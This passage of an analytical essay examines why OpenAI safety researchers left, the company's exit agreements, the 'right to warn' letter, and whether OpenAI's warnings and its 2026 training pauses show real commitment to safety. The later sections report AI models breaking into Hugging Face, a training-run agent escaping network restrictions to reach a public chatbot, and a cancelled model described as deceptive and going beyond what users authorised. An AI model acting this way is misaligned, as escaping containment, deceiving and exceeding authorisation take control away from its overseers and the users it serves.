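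Of the eight who resigned, four gave distrust of OpenAI's leaders or culture as a main reason. Only Adler gave the danger of AI as a main reason, if his fear of the pace of its development counts. Only Leike complained about his team's resources when he left, though Saunders later made the same complaint about that team.

The categories are rough. Leike described a disagreement about priorities, which is milder than Kokotajlo's loss of trust, and Robinson thought both that the danger was growing and that the culture was bad. The two kinds of reason are also connected, since hardly anybody would leave OpenAI over a careless safety culture if they thought its product was harmless. In public, at least, the departing researchers agreed with Altman that AI could be catastrophic, but they disagreed with him about whether OpenAI was acting on that view.

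The eight people in the table are far too few for percentages, and their accounts are not all independent. Saunders and Leike worked on the same team, and Saunders and Kokotajlo campaigned together. Marcus spoke to three people who had left since November 2023, and they consistently described broken promises and lost faith in Altman. But one of them was Saunders, and the other two may already be in the table.

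Another author could easily have chosen a different list. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced in May 2024 that she had quit, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. She said she shared Leike's concerns and that OpenAI needed better decision-making, accountability and transparency. Including her would raise the count for distrust to five out of nine. Johannes Heidecke, Joshua Achiam, Sandhini Agarwal and Chloé Bakalar, who all held senior safety and ethics roles, left around the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). If they left for ordinary career reasons, distrust would be much less common than the table suggests.

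### What leavers had to sign

People with a complaint are more likely than others to publish a reason for leaving, which exaggerates the discontent among those who left. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit terms had a strong opposite effect by discouraging departing employees from criticizing the company.

On the day of Leike's thread, Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Even admitting that the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), often worth millions of dollars. Kokotajlo refused to sign, believing he was giving up a huge sum.

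A second Vox article described how the terms worked in practice. In two cases, OpenAI gave people seven days to sign long, complicated documents. When one of them asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that this was "true for everyone". One former employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his shares and told him he could not take part in future share sales. Shares in a private company are worth very little to an owner who cannot sell them, so OpenAI could use this threat and still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

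Altman apologised the day after the first article, saying he had not known about the provision and should have. The documents make this harder to believe but don't disprove it. His signature appears three times on the founding papers of the company that holds the equity, dated 10 April 2023, and those papers gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel a former employee's shares. A chief executive may well sign such papers without reading every clause. The evidence against Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, is stronger. He told staff that the team had noticed the problem only about a month earlier, but he had signed a termination letter that stated the condition plainly.

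On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares whether or not they had signed, and released them from the ban on criticism "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that "a majority" were released. In a mutual agreement the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Senior people are probably the most likely to have negotiated one, so some of the best-informed former employees may still be bound. The writer Gwern notes that as of July 2025 OpenAI had not given up its power to stop former staff from selling their shares. OpenAI had told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change.

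These terms make it risky to compare departing researchers' public complaints from before and after May 2024. In an invented example, twenty researchers leave in each of two years, and ten of each twenty distrust the leaders. The terms silence eight of the ten in the first year. The terms then change, and only two of the ten keep quiet in the second. The public hears two complaints the first year and eight the next, and concludes that trust has collapsed, although only the terms have changed.

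### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of AI companies, including Saunders, published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Saunders attached it to his testimony. The signers listed dangers ranging from deeper inequality to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction", and pointed out that the companies themselves had acknowledged these risks.

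The signers argued that AI companies know far more than the public about what their models can do and how well their safeguards work, and have financial reasons to avoid oversight. Without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop employees from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much because they protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried the signers was legal.

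They asked companies to accept four principles. Companies should not forbid or punish criticism about risk. They should set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They should let staff discuss such concerns openly, as long as trade secrets are protected. They should not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risk after other channels have failed.

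OpenAI had largely conceded the first point a few weeks earlier, at least on non-disparagement. The last point is much harder for any company to accept, because an employee could be wrong about the risk and the disclosure might help a competitor or a thief. The signers tried to address this objection by agreeing that staff should use the anonymous channel first, once a proper one existed.

In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models, and its security staff found disappearing messages on some of their phones, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Korbak said the company objected to his dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels". The three had been warning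 colleagues about new designs that might make models harder to monitor. They said they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

OpenAI replied that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described, and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. As with Aschenbrenner, both sides agree that the researchers had contact with outsiders but disagree about whether it justified firing them. OpenAI won't publish the details, so the public can't judge which side is right.

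### Grievances and new employers

Former employees can also have reasons to make OpenAI look worse than it is. OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner, which gave him a reason to defend his own conduct. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving, and Anthropic benefits when people think OpenAI is careless. In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about how much he knew of the exit terms. Markov may be right, but he was working for Anthropic by then.

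A new employer does not determine what a departing researcher says, however. Schulman also went to Anthropic, but he defended OpenAI when he left. Departing researchers also do not always consider a competitor safer. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. He had worked at OpenAI before he resigned from Anthropic, according to Axios.

Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his alone. The firm may explain why so many people read his essay, but it doesn't affect whether he was right about the launches. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is the best evidence of sincerity in the group, because he expected it to cost him a fortune and OpenAI promised only later to leave everyone's shares alone. Sincere people can still misjudge their employers, so checkable claims deserve more weight than general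 statements about trust. Saunders's claim about the security holes is checkable, since OpenAI's engineers would know whether he was right.

### The people who stayed

Fortune reported that OpenAI moved the 25 or so remaining members of the Superalignment team into its broader research work, so most of the team did not resign that month. Leike and Saunders are the only members in the table who resigned and publicly blamed the company's conduct.

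The 25 who stayed may not all have been satisfied. Some of Kahn's anonymous sources said they feared losing their jobs, which suggests they still worked at OpenAI when they described how its leaders had refused the team's requests. Others may have stayed because they liked their new projects, needed the salary or thought they could do more good inside. Researchers who stayed for the safety work also had to keep changing teams. OpenAI set up a Mission Alignment team later in 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026, after 16 months, according to The Next Web. Its leader, Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left the company by August.

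## Rival explanations of the gap between warnings and conduct

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team less than a year after Altman signed a statement about the risk of human extinction. People who find this odd usually give one of four explanations. The leaders may have thought that safety comes from releasing and testing models rather than from a separate team. They may have issued the warnings for publicity, or to get rules that favour large companies. They may have believed the warnings but yielded to competition and the need for revenue. Or the team may have been on the losing side of a power struggle that had little to do with anyone's view of the risk.

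More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different expectations about when the trouble began, how OpenAI treated its other safety staff, and what it would do later.

### Safety through releasing models

Altman and Brockman are the natural proponents of this explanation, although they never offered it as a reason for refusing chips. The phrase "harmony of safety and capabilities" in their May 2024 reply to Leike fits Altman's view in January 2023 that the two kinds of work were "almost the same thing". On that view, there was little reason to reserve chips for a separate team. Altman held it ten months before the board crisis and well before Leike complained in public, so he can't have invented it to excuse what happened to the team.

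OpenAI gave governments a similar account. In its update for the UK AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023, it called the empirical understanding of catastrophic risk "nascent" and described safety work divided between two teams, a new Preparedness team and a Safety Systems team that worked on models before and after deployment. An update for the Paris summit (OpenAI, 2025) listed iterative deployment among the foundations of the Preparedness Framework. If people lack knowledge of the danger, and real models are the main source of that knowledge, then releasing models carefully is a reasonable plan.

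On Altman's theory, testing current models mattered most, so a company that believed the theory should have given few resources to the long-range team and ample resources to the testers. The biggest problem for this explanation is that people who did this work complained about how OpenAI handled it. Saunders told the Senate that OpenAI repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour in its testing, and Robinson resigned because he thought it was launching too quickly and with too little care.

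The 20 percent pledge is also hard to explain this way. A leader who thought a separate team unnecessary had no need to promise a fifth of the company's secured compute to the problem it was working on. Perhaps Altman deferred to his chief scientist, or thought a different theory was worth trying while enough chips were available. Both are plausible, but neither is a reason to stop supporting that work after a few months.

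### Publicity and favourable rules

The publicity argument is that a technology dangerous enough to end the world must also be powerful enough to be worth buying. The regulation argument is that warnings can lead to rules that favour large companies. Suppose a licence to develop advanced models costs $10 million in lawyers, tests and paperwork. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but all the revenue of a company that brings in $10 million. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests.

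Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. The investor Marc Andreessen had argued in an essay that June that every campaign for restrictions attracts "Baptists", who believe in the cause, and "bootleggers", who profit from the ban. The terms refer to Prohibition, when preachers and illegal distillers both benefited from laws against selling alcohol. Andreessen said the bootleggers in AI were chief executives who wanted the government to protect them from start-ups. He also had an interest, since his firm invests in start-ups.

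If these critics are right, OpenAI would favour rules that burden others and resist rules that burden itself. Its record is fairly suspicious. Altman asked the Senate to require licences in 2023, but in 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, which would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and by 2025 he had stopped asking for licensing. However, his proposal covered only the most capable models, which spared small companies. Critics can answer that a small company would still need a licence once it tried to catch up.

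Altman's writing from before OpenAI existed is the main evidence against the publicity explanation. In February 2015, when he had no model to advertise and no market position that licensing could protect, he wrote that superhuman machines might end humanity. Critics reply that he was already a prominent investor, and that ten months later the same fear became the reason for founding OpenAI and asking donors to fund it. More importantly, they argue, Altman could sincerely believe his warnings and still benefit from them.

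Critics can say that Altman meant the warnings and also profited from them. This is a good reply, but it gives up most of their original claim, because his insincerity can no longer explain why the Superalignment team was short of chips. They need another explanation, and competition is the obvious one.

The same dispute returned in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quoted Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who objected to words such as "rogue" and "loss of human control" because, in her view, they keep people from distinguishing real autonomy from a badly designed reward on a task the company had set. If she is right, such language could flatter a company by making poor containment look like evidence of a powerful model.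 David Krueger, founder of the advocacy group Evitable, accepted that the danger was real but refused to praise OpenAI for admitting it, saying he would celebrate when the company stopped putting his life at risk.

The disclosures have hurt OpenAI. In November California sued the company, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counted the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company that talked about dangerous AI only to attract customers would presumably choose examples that a prosecutor could not use against it.

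### Competition and revenue

In his lawsuit, Bonta offers another explanation, an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This is one side's allegation, but Leike made much the same complaint about "shiny products" in 2024, and Adler described how a race puts pressure even on responsible laboratories.

The explanation doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Two laboratories might each lose $2 billion in sales by being the only one to delay a model for three months, but almost nothing if both delayed. Their leaders could sincerely want a delay and still release the models on schedule because neither trusts the other to wait. Altman and Brockman came close to describing this problem in November 2026, when they argued for shared safety standards so that progress would not put more cautious developers "at a competitive disadvantage",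 as quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. In their essay, they also praised competition, which they thought drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

On this account, a team preparing for superintelligence is the easiest to deprive of resources because it has no launch date or customers, and nobody will notice for years if it falls behind.

The simplest version of the competition explanation predicts that OpenAI would treat safety worst when it was losing to its competitors, and the record does not fit that well. OpenAI led the industry when its Superalignment team closed in spring 2024. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had overtaken it, with revenue of $11.6 billion to OpenAI's $6.7 billion, and OpenAI's operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra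 upgrade*. Yet OpenAI began pausing its training runs that summer.

Defenders of the explanation could reply that security failures were by then bad for business, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to be cautious. That may well be true, but if revenue explains both the neglect of safety in 2024 and the attention to it in 2026, it is hard to say what conduct would count against the theory. A better test would be whether, in 2023 and 2024, OpenAI also refused chips to other research teams that had nothing to sell. If those teams got the chips they asked for, commercial pressure alone cannot explain what happened to Superalignment.

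### The rupture after November 2023

Nobody seems to have argued at length that the boardroom fight alone destroyed the team, but Kahn's sources came closest. Most of them said the shortages grew worse after Sutskever, the team's best advocate, tried to remove Altman. Budgets in any company tend to depend on alliances, so a group whose co-leader had just tried to fire the chief executive could expect to lose resources whatever it was researching.

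If this is right, someone who did similar work and was on good terms with Altman should have had an easier time. Schulman, who succeeded Leike and had supported Altman in the crisis, fits the prediction, since he had no complaint about OpenAI's support for alignment research. But he is only one person, and he held the job briefly.

However, one of Kahn's sources said the shortages began when the team did, and Leike said safety culture had been neglected for years. OpenAI later broke up its AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams as well, whose heads had not sat on the board that fired Altman. OpenAI probably had some reason besides a grudge against Sutskever for repeatedly dissolving groups with long-range responsibilities.

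The rupture still explains the timing better than its rivals. Altman's theory of safety was at least a year old by the end of the team's first winter, and competition for chips was intense throughout, so neither accounts for a sudden decline. But the rupture doesn't explain why losing one influential person was enough to put a public promise at risk. That is easier to explain if the remaining leaders doubted the team's approach or had more profitable uses for the chips, and probably both. The publicity explanation adds the least, because Altman was giving warnings long before he had anything to sell.

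### What a warning is worth as evidence

Much of the disagreement comes from treating a public warning as strong evidence about the person who gives it. In October 2023 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published a report on how governments and companies can show they mean what they say about AI. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* states that "talk is cheap." The report recommended costly signals, which it defined as statements or actions for which the sender "will pay a price" if they back down or fail to deliver. One of its case studies covered how companies release language models.

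The report is also part of the history of the rupture. Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, wrote it with two co-authors. That November, The New York Times reported that Altman had reprimanded her because he thought it criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic.

An observer learns little about a leader's commitment from a public warning if uncommitted leaders would be almost as likely to give one. A committed leader here means one who would give up money or a competitive lead to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of 100 committed leaders would issue a warning, and that 80 of 100 uncommitted leaders would too, because it makes them look responsible and impresses investors. Of the 170 leaders who warn, 90 are committed, so hearing a warning should raise the observer's estimate of the chance that a leader is committed from 50 percent to only about 53 percent.

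Now suppose that 70 of the committed leaders would give scarce compute to a safety team, but only 20 of the uncommitted ones would. Of those 90 leaders, about 78 percent are committed. Giving up compute is more informative, even though fewer committed leaders would do it, because uncommitted leaders are so much less likely to do it.

| What the leader does | Committed leaders who do it | Uncommitted leaders who do it | Chance that this leader is committed |
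|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a public warning | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 53 percent |
| Hands over scarce compute | 70 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 78 percent |
| Keeps the compute | 30 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 27 percent |

Altman has warned about AI many times, but the warnings are nowhere near independent evidence that he believes them. Someone who found a warning useful in January will probably find it useful again in May, so the tenth adds almost nothing to the first. If they were independent, ten warnings would raise the chance that he believes them to about 76 percent, nearly as much as one transfer of compute would.

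OpenAI's leaders often turned down the Superalignment team's requests, which counts against them, but a good deal less than the last row of the table suggests. That row assumes a committed leader would usually hand over the chips. A committed leader who shares Altman's view that alignment comes from testing each new model would often keep them. If only 40 of the 100 committed leaders would hand them over, the chance that a leader who keeps them is committed rises from 27 to 43 percent.

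Promises fall somewhere between words and acts. CSET lists public commitments as a way of "tying hands", which works because breaking them is embarrassing, provided the audience can tell they have been broken. OpenAI gave no schedule for the 20 percent pledge and published no accounts, so the pledge constrained it only weakly.

In September 2026 Altman also promised independent evaluators access like an employee's, and on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, is to check whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. By early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, had publicly complained that OpenAI had not given the promised access and had reduced the evaluation to part of one model's training.

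OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented an initial offer. He said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) noted that neither side had publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused. The phrase "like an employee's" is less exact than it sounds, as "20 percent" was, because employees at the same company can have very different access.

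Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge but gave OpenAI credit for making them when nobody was forcing it to. ITPro thought political pressure had forced OpenAI to make them, since the company linked the assessments to commitments it had made under a White House accord. The disagreement matters because an observer can't use a step that every company has to take to judge which companies are committed.

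### The pause of September 2026

OpenAI's halt to work on its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 is a better candidate for a costly signal than anything Altman has said. It was the company's second pause in about two months. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also shifting resources towards safety.

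OpenAI described the security work that summer as a "great cost" to frontier research. It also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the inference (the running of a trained model) it monitored. This figure is unrelated to the 20 percent pledged in 2023. If the monitored inference used a tenth of the company's compute, the monitoring would add only 2 percent to the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI would not pass the expense on to customers, and that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. OpenAI was then slowing down without its main competitor.

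The September pause began after another containment failure, when an AI agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions and used a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools, until it had checked the repair and tested the system again. It also decided not to resume training the model from the stopped run. The safety case OpenAI had relied on to justify that run was wrong, because it had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", as the company put it in a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

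OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) presents the pause as part of a policy of pacing development, and concedes that the new requirements slow the company's releases. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家. Altman and Brockman later wrote that it came at a "real competitive cost", NDTV Profit reported, but they gave no figure.

The eleven-day pause took up more than a third of the time OpenAI was then allowing between flagship models. It had released GPT-6 Astra in early September and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra before the end of the month.

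The pause cost OpenAI less because it did not cover the whole company, which launched GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September at a fifth of the price of its flagship. OpenAI was also short of computing capacity. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. If some of the idle training chips could serve customers instead, the company recovered part of what it lost. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the agent's escape is enough to explain the pause.

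OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, during the pause, but the company told The Wall Street Journal that the model was not among those paused. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the model was more deceptive and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Altman treated the cancellation as normal business, because the model would not have been good for users. By his account, the cancellation is weak evidence of commitment, since an uncommitted company would also avoid selling a model that misleads its customers.

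The pause is stronger evidence of commitment than a warning, but the company had a strong selfish motive for it too. After the Hugging Face incident, another break-in could have brought lawsuits and driven away customers. Suppose 90 of 100 committed companies would pause after such an escape, and 60 of 100 uncommitted ones would do the same out of fear. The pause then raises the probability of commitment from 50 to 60 percent, a much smaller increase than a transfer of scarce compute provides.

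A pause without any incident would be much stronger evidence of commitment. If 40 in 100 committed companies would pause this way, but only 5 in 100 uncommitted ones, the same calculation puts the chance of commitment at 89 percent. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology site, Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said it had decided this independently of any security incident. If that is accurate, the delay is better evidence of commitment than OpenAI's pause, though Anthropic also had a commercial lead that made waiting easier.

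OpenAI's allocation of researchers is more encouraging. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the working weeks the company recorded for safety and alignment rose by 77 percent from January to September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Growth sped up after July, but the comparison starts in January, so not all of the increase can have been a reaction to Hugging Face. Part of the increase came from new hires and the rest from researchers who moved from other work. Moving them was a sacrifice for OpenAI, because they could have been improving products.

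A leader's commitment in September 2026 is weak evidence of his commitment two and a half years earlier, because much had changed by then. Sutskever and Leike had long since left, as had Murati, who had helped refuse their team's requests. Altman and Brockman were still in charge, but they had since seen OpenAI's models break into another company, and Altman had publicly changed his mind about where the danger arises.

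OpenAI also paused in response to a different kind of problem, the escape of an existing agent from an existing system. Someone who believes in learning from each new model would readily have paused after that, and so would someone who cared mostly about revenue and feared another scandal. The Superalignment team had asked for chips to study systems that nobody had built, at a time when no model had broken into anything. Refusing that request in 2024 is compatible with stopping a dangerous training run in 2026, whichever explanation of the refusal is correct.
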